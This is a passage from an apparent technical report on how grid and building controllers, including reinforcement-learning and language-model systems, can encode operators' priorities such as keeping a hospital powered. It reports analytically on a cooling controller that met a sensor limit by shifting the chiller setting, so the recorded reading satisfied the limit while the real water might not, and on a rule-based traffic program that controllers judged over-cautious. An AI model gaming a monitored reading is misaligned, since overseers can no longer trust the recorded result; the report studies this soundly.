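The remaining axiom, continuity, is the one at issue. It requires that if operators prefer A to B and B to C, they consider some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B. Let A be the outcome in which everything stays on, B the loss of the housing and C the loss of the hospital. There must then be a probability of losing the hospital at which operators are indifferent between running that risk and cutting the housing. This probability is 25 per cent at a weight of 8 and 0.1 per cent at a weight of 2,000. If operators would cut the housing to avoid any risk to the hospital, however small, no such probability exists, so no weight can represent their preference.

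Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, drop continuity and keep the other three axioms. They build on a theorem that Hausner published in 1954: without continuity, each outcome gets a list of numbers instead of one, and the entries form a strict ranking. Hausner's theorem leaves the length of the list open. The 2025 paper adds an axiom named Safety First, under which one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes an option worse than every option without it. Two numbers are then enough:

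- a safe outcome o has utility (0, u(o))
- the unsafe outcome has utility (−1, 0)

The first entry's average over a plan's possible outcomes is minus the probability of disaster. In the example, leaving the housing on scores −0.2 and cutting it scores 0, so the controller cuts the housing, and would do so even if the risk of disaster were one in a billion.

The paper extends this result to sequences of decisions, assuming that past events do not change preferences about the future. In its safety example, an agent takes four steps on a small map, where leaving any of three coloured states carries a 10 per cent chance of the unsafe outcome. From the green state, under the best policy the agent goes left because it is safer, giving up a high reward to the right. From the red state, both directions are equally safe, so the agent goes right to collect more reward. The agent has to track both the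 probability of staying safe and the expected reward, because neither alone is enough to choose correctly from both states.

A strict ranking has a practical advantage over the more common approach of maximising one quantity subject to a limit on the expected value of another. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, in any finite problem with suitable discounting of later steps, a strict ranking has a best policy that prescribes one action in each state, wherever the process starts. With a limit on an expected value, the best policy may have to choose actions at random. Suppose operators limit the hospital's risk from the overloaded line to 10 per cent. Cutting power to the housing gives a risk of zero and leaving it on gives 20 per cent, so the policy that cuts the least load on average within the limit is to toss a coin, which a control room would struggle to justify to the households.

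### The price of a strict ranking

The main objection to strict rankings becomes much more serious under uncertainty. In the examples with known outcomes, many plans tied on the hospital because they all kept it powered, so the controller could consider the housing. When every plan carries a slightly different risk to the hospital, plans almost never tie, and lower priorities hardly ever affect the choice.

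Suppose the hospital's risk of an outage on a given day is 10 in a million with the housing on and 9 in a million with it off. A controller that strictly ranks the hospital first would cut power to the housing. If it faced the same choice every day, these cuts would prevent one hospital outage about every 2,700 years on average. Some of the people in those homes depend on electric heating or medical equipment, so the ranking could well cause more deaths than it prevented. Operators who put the hospital first were probably thinking of a choice between two outages and did not mean to endorse this.

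Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict rankings suit only objectives that cannot be traded off, and say that such cases may be uncommon in practice. Rounding the controller's risk estimates would keep the housing on, but it would also make a strict ranking equivalent to a large finite weight. A defender of the ranking could justify rounding on the grounds that no forecast is precise enough to distinguish 9 in a million from 10 in a million. If the controller rounds to the nearest 1 in 10,000, the two plans tie. Any difference that remains in the hospital's risk is then at least 1 in 10,000, and any weight above 20,000 makes a difference of that size outweigh the loss of the housing.

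A threshold is a more direct remedy. The controller could ignore any risk to the hospital below 1 in 1,000 and decide on other grounds, but these risks accumulate. A controller that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and if each carries an independent risk of 1 in 1,000, the hospital has a 25 per cent chance of losing power that day. To keep the daily risk at 1 in 1,000, the risk from each decision would have to stay below about 3.5 in a million. Operators who set a threshold must therefore also specify the period it covers.

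Slack is a tolerance measured from the best achievable result. The controller finds the lowest possible risk to the hospital, keeps every plan within the tolerance, and chooses among those plans by the next priority. Unlike a fixed threshold, this rule always leaves at least one plan, even on a day when every risk is high. It can behave oddly, though. Suppose the tolerance is 1 in 1,000 and there are three plans:

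| Feeders cut | Risk to the hospital | Load cut (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Housing and factory | 0 | 13 |
| Housing | 0.8 in 1,000 | 8 |
| Factory | 1.6 in 1,000 | 5 |

The lowest risk is zero, so cutting only the factory falls outside the tolerance, and the controller cuts the housing. If the operators rule out cutting both feeders at once, the lowest remaining risk is 0.8 in 1,000. The factory plan is then within the tolerance, and the controller chooses it because it cuts less load. The hospital's risk doubles because the operators excluded a plan that the controller was not going to use.

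A chance constraint limits the probability that a condition is broken. Suppose forecasters expect 16 MW of supply for the network's 20 MW of demand, with errors that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of 0.5 MW. The operators want only a small probability ε that the connected feeders will draw more than the supply, since a shortfall could trip any feeder, including the hospital's. The constraint becomes a safety margin:

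connected load ≤ 16 − k × 0.5

where k depends on ε. If ε is 5 per cent, k is 1.64 and the connected load can be up to 15.2 MW. Cutting the factory leaves 15 MW connected, which is acceptable. If ε is 0.1 per cent, k is 3.09 and the limit falls to 14.5 MW, so the controller has to cut the housing.

The result depends on the accuracy of the error forecast. Cutting the factory leaves a margin of 1 MW, or two standard deviations, and a 2.3 per cent chance of a shortfall. If the true standard deviation is 1 MW rather than 0.5 MW, the chance is 16 per cent. A chance constraint also treats a shortfall of 0.1 MW the same as one of 10 MW, and does nothing to reduce the risk further once it is within the limit.

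All these remedies bring back the kind of number that a strict ranking was meant to avoid. A chance constraint over a stated period is probably the best of them for encoding operators' priorities, because operators can compare "one outage in 50 years" with the hospital's own records but have nothing to compare with a weight of 2,000.

### Training a controller to respect limits

The controllers considered so far calculate their decisions from a model of the network. In reinforcement learning, a program instead learns from experience which actions work. At each step it observes the state of the system, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that the designers define. It builds a policy, which assigns an action to each state, to maximize the expected total reward. Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that this works where it is easier to build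 a simulator than to write down how the system behaves. However, the program can settle on a poor policy without any sign of it.

If the designers put priorities into the reward as penalties, the earlier arithmetic still applies, because the program maximises the expected total reward. Even with a penalty for losing the hospital, the program will take some risk of losing it.

Constrained reinforcement learning lets designers state a limit and leaves the penalty to the training. The program maximises expected reward on condition that the expected amount of violation stays at or below a level d. It multiplies violations by a weight λ, and adjusts λ as it learns:

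λ ← λ + η × (estimated violation − d)

where η sets the size of the adjustment and λ stays between zero and a chosen maximum. If violations exceed the limit, the weight rises, and if they fall below it, the weight falls. The limit applies to the average over the situations in training, however, so a good average can hide a few bad failures.

Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, tested what this does in a simulated house in Brussels whose heat pump has to keep the temperature within set bounds while using little electricity. They ran two types of learned controller and a model predictive controller, which plans ahead using a model, each in two versions. One version added a weighted penalty for discomfort, with 12 weights from 0.02 to 2. The other treated the bounds as hard constraints, with d set to zero for the learned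 controllers.

Every "hard" controller still broke the bounds. Over two weeks, the planning controller accumulated 4.3 degree-hours of violation and the two learned controllers 7.5 and 12.7, where one degree-hour is one degree outside the bounds for one hour. Some violation was unavoidable because some tests began outside the bounds and the house had no cooling. With d at zero, λ could only rise, and in every run it reached its maximum of 100. From then on, the hard limit acted as a weight of 100, a value the designers had chosen when they set the maximum.

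The simulation also measured the energy needed to approach "never". At weights between 0.05 and 0.4, avoiding one degree-hour of discomfort took at most 0.003 kWh per square metre. Going from a weight of 2 to the hard limit took 0.069 kWh for the planning controller, and 0.13 and 0.39 kWh for the learned ones. In this house, the way the designers expressed the priority affected energy use more than the algorithm did. The choice between a penalty and a hard limit changed energy use by 7 to 33 per cent, while the three types of controller differed by at most 2 per cent at the largest weight.

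Lexicographic training builds a strict ranking of priorities into the learning. In the main method from *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022), the program keeps a separate estimate of future reward for each priority. In each state, it finds the actions within a small tolerance of the best for the top priority, then narrows them by the second priority, and so on. Unlike setting d, this does not require designers to know in advance how much safety is attainable.

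The tolerance is again a form of slack, and the losses it allows can add up over time. Skalse and colleagues show that the total loss on the top priority can reach the tolerance divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the factor by which the program discounts each later step. With γ at 0.99, that is 100 times the tolerance. Their proof that the method finds the right policy assumes that the program keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely, and they offer no guarantee of safety while it learns. A utility could not let a program experiment this way on a live network, so it would have to train the program in a simulator.

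*Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) reduces this problem for continuous actions, such as the force a robot's motor applies. The program learns the top-priority task first. When it learns the next task, it may choose only actions that are nearly optimal for the first, because all others score minus infinity. In simulated robots, this kept the priorities intact while the program learned the lower tasks. But the program learns the top task without restriction, and the designers still have to choose a threshold for each tier.

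The remaining approach leaves the learned policy unchanged and checks each proposed action before the equipment carries it out. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a cooling controller that first learned by imitation and then had its proposed actions corrected. This led to far fewer temperature violations than adding penalties to the reward. The best-documented trials on real equipment also filtered proposed actions.

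### The DeepMind, Google and Trane cooling trials

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials by Google, the AI laboratory DeepMind and the cooling-equipment company Trane. A learned controller ran two chilled-water plants, one for a university campus and one for a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes it chose 12 settings, including water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps to run. Its reward was the energy the plant saved.

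The controller had to respect 59 limits on its own actions and 24 limits on future sensor readings. It generated up to about 100,000 combinations of settings that met all the action limits. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use and the constrained readings for each combination over the next 15 minutes. The controller discarded a combination unless

μ + σ ≤ u

where μ is the networks' average prediction for a reading, σ is the spread of their predictions and u is the limit. Suppose a water temperature must not exceed 45°F (7.2°C). A combination with an average prediction of 44.2°F and a spread of 0.5 passes, while one with 44.6°F and a spread of 0.6 fails. The controller usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5 per cent of decisions it tried something promising but uncertain in order to learn.

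This filter resembles a chance constraint that allows a fairly high probability of violation. If the spread matched the true forecast error and the errors were normally distributed, a combination that only just passed would break the limit about 16 per cent of the time.

Each trial lasted three months. The learned controller and Trane's existing rule-based one ran the plant on alternate days, and the team compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. It kept sensor readings within their limits about as often as the existing controller did. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment ran close to its maximum and the controller had fewer choices. Load shedding happens in those conditions, so the average savings are a poor guide to how much a learned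 controller would help there.

The team's experience with the limits is more relevant to load shedding than the savings are. The facility managers could tolerate small violations of the limits on sensor readings, which suggests soft constraints, but Luo and colleagues found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values" for the violations. They also could not guarantee that future readings would stay within hard limits, because that depends on the weather and on the accuracy of the predictions. The filter was a compromise that kept the readings within limits only if the predictions were right.

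The same distinction applies on an electricity network, where "never" can refer to the controller's own actions or to what happens to the hospital. A filter can guarantee that the controller never opens the hospital's breaker, but the hospital can still lose power because of a fault or a collapse in frequency.

Even a limit on a sensor reading may not protect what the people who set it intended. In one case, the limit was 45°F at the main sensor on the supply pipe, but the sensor inside the chiller read 2°F higher. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the main sensor read 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it was if the main sensor was right. If the main sensor was wrong, the water would have been too warm even though the recorded supply temperature met the limit.

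The filter also needed considerable manual adjustment. Chillers could switch on and off at most once every two hours, so before shutting one down the controller had to predict whether the others could handle the load for that long, but its networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The team therefore set the number of running chillers with rules based on expert advice and past data, rather than leaving it to the learned policy.

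The team also had to adjust the limits. The managers had never had to write them down so rigorously, and several times the limits conflicted, so that no combination of settings satisfied them all. Engineers then had to trace the conflict and ask which limits were really necessary. They found further errors by comparing the learned controller with Trane's, which sometimes took actions that nobody objected to but that the limits forbade the learned controller to take. The team relaxed those limits. These mistakes would have been much harder to spot without an existing controller for comparison.

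Control returned to Trane's controller whenever no combination remained or a violation exceeded a tolerable amount, and staff could also switch the learned controller off at any time. An operator then had to switch it back on by hand. This is a sensible way to handle infeasibility in a cooling plant, where the old controller is always a safe alternative, but in a severe power shortage the old procedure may have no acceptable plan either.

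### Field trials in 2025 and 2026

Later trials have confirmed that learned controllers can save energy in real buildings, but people still have to set the penalties. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods in an occupied house in Indiana, each for about a month of winter weather. Compared with a constant thermostat setting, the learned controller cut the heat pump's energy use by 20.9 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 38.3) and the planning controller cut it by 18.1 per cent (4.4 to 30.9). The intervals overlap widely, so the trial does not show which saves more.

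The learned controller also kept the house colder, so some of its saving came from providing less heat, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. Its designers had set the price of discomfort by hand, at 3 dollars per degree-hour, after trying values in simulation. The planning controller recalculated its price every 12 hours to keep predicted dissatisfaction below 10 per cent, but it then multiplied the result by factors its designers had also chosen by hand, 1.1 in the day and 0.2 at night.

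The learned controller began with almost no internal weight on temperature and raised it sharply on the first day, after it had failed to keep the house warm. Learning a priority by first failing to meet it is tolerable in home heating but not in a hospital's power supply. The controller's model of the house also drifted during the month until it implied that sunshine cooled the building. The controller still worked reasonably well, but a filter that relied on such a model could reject safe actions and pass unsafe ones.

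In *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, Shi and Jones (2026) let the user set the amount of violation directly, by giving the planning controller a budget of degree-hours per time step. With 15-minute steps, for example, a budget of 0.02 allows the temperature to be outside its bounds by 0.08 degrees on average. The controller widens the bounds a little to save energy when the house has used less than its budget so far, and tightens them again when it has used more.

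The pair tested the method in an occupied home in early 2026, with six days for each budget, and ran an ordinary penalty-based version for two days at each of three weights:

| Setting | Average violation (degree-hours per step) |
|---|---|
| Budget 0.015 | 0.0145 |
| Budget 0.030 | 0.0278 |
| Budget 0.050 | 0.0284 |
| Penalty weight 50 | 0.0057 |
| Penalty weight 5 | 0.0155 |
| Penalty weight 1 | 0.0537 |

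Two of the budgets predicted the result closely. The third went partly unused because the weather was mild. As expected, higher penalty weights led to less violation, but nobody could have predicted the amounts from the values 50, 5 and 1. The test provides little evidence about energy savings because the weather differed between runs. It does show that users can state a limit in units they understand and that a controller can stay within it, at least over several days in one house.

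A budget of this kind suits losses that people can make up for later. A cold hour on Monday and a warm one on Tuesday may average out to acceptable comfort, but a reliable supply the following week can't make up for a patient's death in an outage. A budget of hours without power per household could work well for the rotating outages in the housing area. It would also reflect the concern that led Lincoln's staff to shorten their rotation in the 2021 storm.

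Evidence from larger buildings is growing. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, describes a learned controller that Silvestri and colleagues ran in a real building for a two-month cooling season. It controlled temperature 68 per cent better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites Zhan and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that a learned controller in a working data centre achieved energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent. However, *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes the use of such controllers in production-scale data centres as still at an early stage.

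None of these trials could have tested a protection as strict as the hospital's. Temperatures cross their bounds often, so a few weeks of data can show how a controller behaves. But to show with 95 per cent confidence that a controller fails a protected load in fewer than 1 in 1,000 shortages, a utility would need about 3,000 shortages in a row without a failure, which would take 300 years at ten shortages a year.

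## Asking operators to state their priorities

Somebody has to supply the weights, rankings, limits and tolerated risks, and the operators are the obvious people to ask. An engineer who simply asks them for a list will probably get something like Lincoln Electric System's policy on critical loads. That policy is useful, but it left out the one-hour rotation that staff adopted in the 2021 storm.

### Why experts cannot simply list what they know

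Experienced operators often recognise a situation and know what to do without working through rules. They recall this knowledge when the situation recurs, so an operator asked about priorities in a meeting room in July may not think of how a two-hour outage affects a house in extreme cold.

Other priorities are hard to express even when operators are aware of them. The facility managers in the cooling trials, for example, struggled to set penalties for small violations. Air traffic controllers expect standard flows, tidy headings and manoeuvres that look natural. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes such preferences as extremely challenging to encode in a cost function. An optimiser that lacks these preferences can find routes that meet every mathematical constraint but look erratic to controllers and may be hard for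 them to give to pilots in standard phrases.

### Interviews about past decisions

The critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s from interviews with fire commanders, avoids asking for general rules. The interviewer asks about one real incident and goes over it several times:

1. The operator chooses an incident in which their own judgement made a difference and tells it from start to finish.
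2. The interviewer draws up a timeline, checks it with the operator and marks each point where someone could have acted differently.
3. At each of these points, the interviewer asks what the operator noticed, what they wanted to achieve, and which options they rejected and why.
4. The interviewer then changes one fact at a time and asks whether the decision would have changed.

The last step is the most useful for automation because it would turn the Lincoln staff's account of one storm into a conditional rule with a threshold. They could say whether they would have shortened the rotation if the temperature had been just below freezing, or if most homes had kept their heating during an outage.

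The method covers only situations that someone has experienced. This is a serious gap for load shedding, which many operators have never ordered. Memory is also unreliable, and people who know a decision turned out well tend to remember better reasons for it than they had at the time. The interviews rarely produce numbers, so an engineer may learn that an operator put the hospital before the housing but not how much more the hospital mattered.

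### Pairwise comparison

Pairwise comparison does produce numbers. In the version that the mathematician Thomas Saaty devised in the 1970s, operators compare two items at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose an interviewer asks how many times worse it is to lose one feeder than another. The operator answers 3 for the hospital against the pumps, 3 for the pumps against the housing, and 5 for the hospital against the housing. The reverse comparisons are the reciprocals:

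| | Hospital | Pumps | Housing | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.637 |
| Pumps | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.258 |
| Housing | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.105 |

The geometric mean of the hospital's row is the cube root of 1 × 3 × 5. Dividing each row's mean by the sum of the three means gives the weights.

The answers do not quite agree with each other. If the hospital matters three times as much as the pumps, and the pumps three times as much as the housing, the hospital should matter nine times as much as the housing, not five. Saaty's test measures this with the matrix's largest eigenvalue, λ, which equals the number of items, n, when the answers agree perfectly. Here λ is 3.04, so

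(λ − n) / (n − 1) = 0.019

Random answers to a three-item comparison have an average consistency index of about 0.58. The operator's index divided by that average is 0.03, well below the customary limit of 0.1, so an analyst would accept the weights.

The test checks only whether the answers agree with each other, so it would not reveal that the operator and the engineer had understood the question differently. Suppose the factory is closed for the weekend and supply is 3 MW short. The operator was comparing whole feeders, so losing the housing counts as 0.105 and losing the pumps as 0.258, and the controller should cut the housing. If the engineer treats the same numbers as weights per megawatt, losing the housing counts as 8 MW × 0.105 = 0.84 and losing the pumps as 3 MW × 0.258 = 0.77, so the controller cuts the water pumps instead.

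The number of questions also grows quickly, because comparing n items in pairs takes n(n − 1)/2 answers. That is 45 for the wastewater plant's ten groups but 2,145 for its 66 loads. The scale stops at 9, so an operator who would never give up the hospital for any number of homes cannot express that. The comparisons leave out circumstances, such as how full the water tanks are.

### Questions about trade-offs

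An interviewer can instead describe a concrete trade-off and adjust it until the operator finds the two sides equally bad. For example, the interviewer could ask whether the operator would black out the housing for 10 hours to spare the hospital a one-hour blackout, and then ask the same about 100 hours. Suppose the operator settles on 50 hours.

The same question is also worth asking in terms of risk. Would you cut power to the housing area for an hour to remove a 1 in 100 risk that the hospital loses power for an hour? Suppose the operator says yes, and keeps saying yes until the risk falls to 1 in 1,000. By the operator's earlier answer, an hour without power at the hospital is as bad as 50 hours in the housing area, so the cut is worthwhile only if the risk is above 1 in 50. The answer about risk implies 1,000 hours, which is 20 times as many.

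Disagreements like this are common because people's answers depend on how the interviewer asks the question. The best response is probably to show operators both results and ask which they want to keep. Some will revise a number. Others will realise that they reject any exchange rate, so a strict ranking or a limit on the hospital's risk would suit them better than a weight. The questions use hours and outages, which operators understand, but are still hypothetical and cover only the losses the interviewer thought to mention.

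### Criticising a machine's plans

People often find it easier to say what is wrong with a plan than to describe a good one. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) measured how much such criticism helps, using a simplified version of a real school scheduling problem from San Francisco. Ten schools must each start at one of three times, which allows 59,049 schedules. Principals, parents and transport staff tend to state their goals loosely and discover some of their requirements only when they see a proposed schedule.

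The team ran nearly 3,500 conversations between a program that proposes schedules and a language model playing one of these people. Each simulated person had a hidden formula for scoring schedules but spoke like an ordinary principal or parent. Conversation led to the best schedule by that formula 65 per cent of the time. A single exchange did so 17 per cent of the time, even when the simulated person tried to mention everything relevant at the start. The formula stayed fixed throughout, so the result shows that conversation helps bring out existing preferences. The study did not test what happens when real people change their minds as they talk.

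Air traffic researchers are trying the same approach with real controllers. Kent and colleagues are developing Agent Mallard, a program for airspace in which aircraft follow fixed parallel lanes. It sorts each conflict between two aircraft by their vertical movement, relative heading and relative speed, and looks up a ranked list of manoeuvres for that type. The general library runs in this order:

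1. Move both aircraft sideways to lanes on the same side.
2. Send one aircraft down.
3. Send one aircraft up, if the lower level is unavailable.
4. Separate the aircraft sideways while they exchange levels.
5. Match their speeds so that one trails the other.
6. Try additional strategies or variants.

Mallard tries the ranked options in order, simulating the whole sector up to an hour ahead, including cases where the wind changes or radio contact fails. It accepts the first plan that keeps every aircraft safely apart. The ranking therefore makes the priorities for action explicit, so controllers can read and dispute them.

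Kent and colleagues showed the library and example conflicts to working UK controllers and instructors. The controllers thought the logic broadly matched their own reasoning, and their comments led to several changes in the rankings and settings. The team has proposed, but not yet tested, a more systematic scheme in which controllers would watch Mallard handle training scenarios and either accept each solution or offer one they prefer. Their alternatives could add strategies to the library, change the order, or show that the order should depend on circumstances such as weather or the needs of the next sector.

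The scheme's main strength is that controllers can object to a plan's strategy. If a controller says "I would have descended the second aircraft", an engineer knows which line of the list to reconsider, whereas a complaint about a conventional optimiser's route could concern any of its weights. A controller's approval is less informative, because they may approve a sound plan that they would never have chosen. Controllers may also disagree with one another, and Kent and colleagues hope to learn how much.

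In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching two other programs run a simulated sector. Hawk follows rules and decides only the next instruction to each aircraft, while Falcon optimises the plans of many aircraft together. When controllers selected an aircraft, the display marked the other aircraft that each program treated as relevant to it. For Falcon, the display also showed the full plans.

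In one case, Hawk marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers thought this was too cautious because "the catch up speed is 12 knots, which is basically nothing". At that speed, the faster aircraft takes 25 minutes to gain 5 nautical miles, the minimum horizontal separation. The controllers also could not see why Hawk was still steering another aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation, and called this "over controlling".

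Few controllers would have thought to list "ignore slow catch-ups". But the comment is about one case, and an engineer needs a general rule, which might be to ignore any catch-up that will take more than T minutes to reach the minimum separation. The comment does not specify T, so someone would have to find it by showing the controllers faster catch-ups and shorter gaps until they began to worry.

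Controllers also need to understand a plan before they can criticise it. They valued Falcon's complete plans but found them "a lot to interpret", and they generally found Hawk's behaviour easier to judge. These findings are preliminary, and Procter and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part. Controllers can comment only on situations that the simulator presents, so this method misses rare events unless somebody writes scenarios for them.

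### From instructions to constraints

Operators already state priorities to one another in ordinary language, and a language model can translate them for a solver. In *From Natural Language to Solver-Ready Power System Optimization* (2025), the model writes the optimisation problem and standard software solves it. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) generalise this division of labour in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*. The language model interprets the request and selects the tools, a trusted program does the arithmetic, and the operator sees the result only if it passes a separate check against physical and operating limits.

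The translation is the weak point. Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ProOPF*, tested it on 121 requests that four power-system experts had prepared. Each request asks for a change to a standard program that finds the cheapest safe output for a set of power stations. The team ran the language model's code and counted it as correct if the optimal cost matched the experts'. The table gives the best result from six models, with worked examples in the prompt:

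| Type of request | Cases | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit numbers, such as "increase the load at bus 7 by 10%" | 36 | 94% |
| Explicit numbers and a new type of constraint or objective | 29 | 38% |
| A description, such as a heatwave that makes power lines sag | 30 | 7% |
| A description and a new type of constraint or objective | 26 | 0% |

For the descriptions, the test supplied the numbers, so the models only had to work out which quantities a heatwave affects, such as line limits. The models date from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. When the team gave two of the models reference code and guidelines for turning descriptions into changes in quantities, their scores on both types of description rose to between 23 and 27 per cent. Much of what the models lacked was knowledge that grid engineers have but had not put into the request.

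Other systems have the language model propose actions, which a simulator then checks. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, the model can answer only with commands to open named lines or to do nothing. A program rejects any answer that opens an unavailable line or more than three extra lines. On a test network with 118 buses (the nodes where lines, generators and loads connect), the power-flow calculation failed for half of the original model's plans. Training the model on optimal plans reduced the failure rate to below 10%.

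Chowdhury and Li (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration*, use a similar check when several language models plan how to restore power after an outage. The models choose from a shortlist of possible actions, and a simulator tests each plan for voltage and line loading. A simulator of this kind can show that a plan is physically safe, but it has no information about who should get power back first. That priority enters through the score that produces the shortlist:

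score = 0.40 × O + 0.25 × U + 0.35 × C

O is the load that the action restores, multiplied by a priority weight. U is the extra load that later actions could then reach, and C is 1 for a critical load and 0 otherwise. Being critical counts as much as 0.875 units of weighted load. Because O is an amount of power and C is not, the size of this bonus depends on the unit of power: it is large if the unit is a megawatt and almost nothing if it is a kilowatt.

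Some rules depend too much on context to be easily written as constraints. Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration*, leave such rules in words. While a controller learns in a simulator, a language model scores its results against the rules, and the score becomes part of the reward. A human expert reviews doubtful scores and can correct them or change the scoring guide. On a 30-bus network, the trained controller broke 7.4 per cent of its limits without the language model, 4.3 per cent with it, and 2.5 per cent when the expert's corrections were added. On a 118-bus network the rate fell much less, from 9.6 to 9.3 and then 8.3 per cent.

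The test covered only physical limits, such as voltage and line loading, so the results do not show whether the controller learned the rules stated only in words. Even if it did, including a rule only as part of the reward is a poor way to protect a hospital, because other parts of the reward can outweigh it.

### "Keep the hospital on"

*Large Language Models integration in Smart Grids* (2025) gives "Prioritize power flow to the hospital district during the storm" as an example of an instruction an operator might give a language model. Even the shorter instruction "keep the hospital on" has several meanings. Take the four-feeder network again, with 13 MW of supply for 20 MW of demand and a controller that cuts as few megawatts as possible. Suppose the hospital now has a generator with eight hours of fuel, and that it also runs a clinic on the housing feeder. Let b be 1 while the generator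 supplies the hospital and 0 otherwise.

| What the operator means | Constraint | Feeders cut |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own feeder stays on | x(hospital) = 1 | Housing, or pumps and factory |
| The clinic is part of the hospital | x(hospital) = 1 and x(housing) = 1 | Pumps and factory |
| Power from the generator is enough | x(hospital) + b ≥ 1, with b = 1 for at most 8 hours | Hospital and pumps |
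| The feeder stays on for the next hour | x(hospital) = 1 until the hour ends | Housing, or pumps and factory; after an hour, hospital and pumps |
| The feeder stays on, but not at the expense of the water supply | x(hospital) = 1 and x(pumps) = 1 | Housing |

The most literal reading does not specify which other loads to cut to keep the hospital supplied. Cutting the housing sheds 8 MW, and so does cutting the pumps and the factory together, so the solver will return whichever option it happens to find. If the generator's power counts as supply, the controller disconnects the hospital from the grid at once and uses up the generator's fuel. If the instruction lasts only an hour, the controller disconnects the hospital when the hour ends, possibly without anyone expecting it. The operator has also not said whether the instruction is a hard constraint. If it is and supply falls below 4 MW,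 every version that requires the hospital's feeder to stay on becomes infeasible.

All these plans are physically valid, so checking the solver's output would not reveal the ambiguity. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes an assistant of the same name for grid studies, which can ask the user for clarification when a solver's result fails such a check. Here the system would have to ask before it solves anything.

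Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, tested whether language models ask for missing facts before they write down an optimisation problem. They took 100 complete problems and hid a total of 178 facts, such as whether unmet demand carries a penalty. The model could question a simulated user, who answered only what it asked, and the model had to declare when it was ready to write the problem down. The best unmodified model, Opus 4.8, uncovered all the important facts in 58 per cent of runs. On average, it also made an unconfirmed assumption in roughly four or five cases out of ten.

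The team's own method keeps a running list of unresolved points, including which rules are hard and which are soft, and lets the user choose from three possible answers or write their own. With another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, this raised the success rate from 51 to 67.5 per cent, but it also raised the average number of questions from about two to ten. Ten questions are reasonable when a utility is drawing up its shedding plan, but too many for an operator with a 30-minute deadline, as Entergy had in Louisiana.

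A controller can save time by solving the problem once for each possible answer and asking only questions whose answers could change the plan. With 13 MW of supply, cutting power to the housing is acceptable under every reading in the table except the one that includes the clinic, so the controller should ask, "Does this include the clinic on the housing feeder?" In a shortage of only 3 MW, it would cut power to the pumps under every reading except the one that protects the water supply, so it should ask about the water.

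*SAILOR* (Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández, 2026) automates a similar idea for missing numbers. Its program finds every number that the language model had to guess, varies each one to see how much the solution changes, and asks about those with a large effect and high uncertainty. Across 1,723 test problems, it asked 1.4 to 5.7 questions on average, depending on the set of problems, and recovered the right optimal value in 27 to 88 per cent of cases. Ranking the questions by their effect on the solution brought no clear benefit, possibly because the team had deliberately hidden influential numbers, which left few unimportant questions to skip.

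The simulated user in these tests always had the exact number, but a control-room operator may not know how long the hospital's generator can run. A utility could ask the hospital about the generator and the clinic months in advance and store the answers with the feeder's record. The operator would then only have to answer questions that depend on the day, such as how long the shortage will last and how much water is in the tanks.

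## Inferring priorities from past decisions

Operators' logs record what they did when customers were about to lose power, whereas in interviews they answer questions about hypothetical shortages. An engineer can infer priorities that would explain the logged decisions, including some that operators never thought to mention. The main difficulty is that many sets of priorities can explain the same decisions.

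### Inverse optimisation

Inverse optimisation starts from decisions that people have made and calculates which objective would make those decisions optimal. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) describes the basic version, in which the constraints are known and only the objective is missing.

For load shedding, the engineer knows the feeders' loads Pᵢ, the supply G and the plan x̂ that the operators chose, but not the weights wᵢ. The cost of a plan is the same weighted sum as before:

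C(w, x) = Σ wᵢPᵢ(1 − xᵢ)

and the operators' plan is optimal if no permitted plan costs less:

C(w, x̂) ≤ C(w, x) for every plan x with Σ Pᵢxᵢ ≤ G

Each plan the operators passed over gives one inequality, and any set of weights that satisfies all the inequalities is consistent with the decision. Setting every weight to zero always satisfies them, because every plan then scores zero. The engineer therefore has to fix the scale, for example by setting the weight on housing to 1 per megawatt. If many sets of weights remain, a common rule is to take the one closest to an initial guess, so the result depends partly on that guess.

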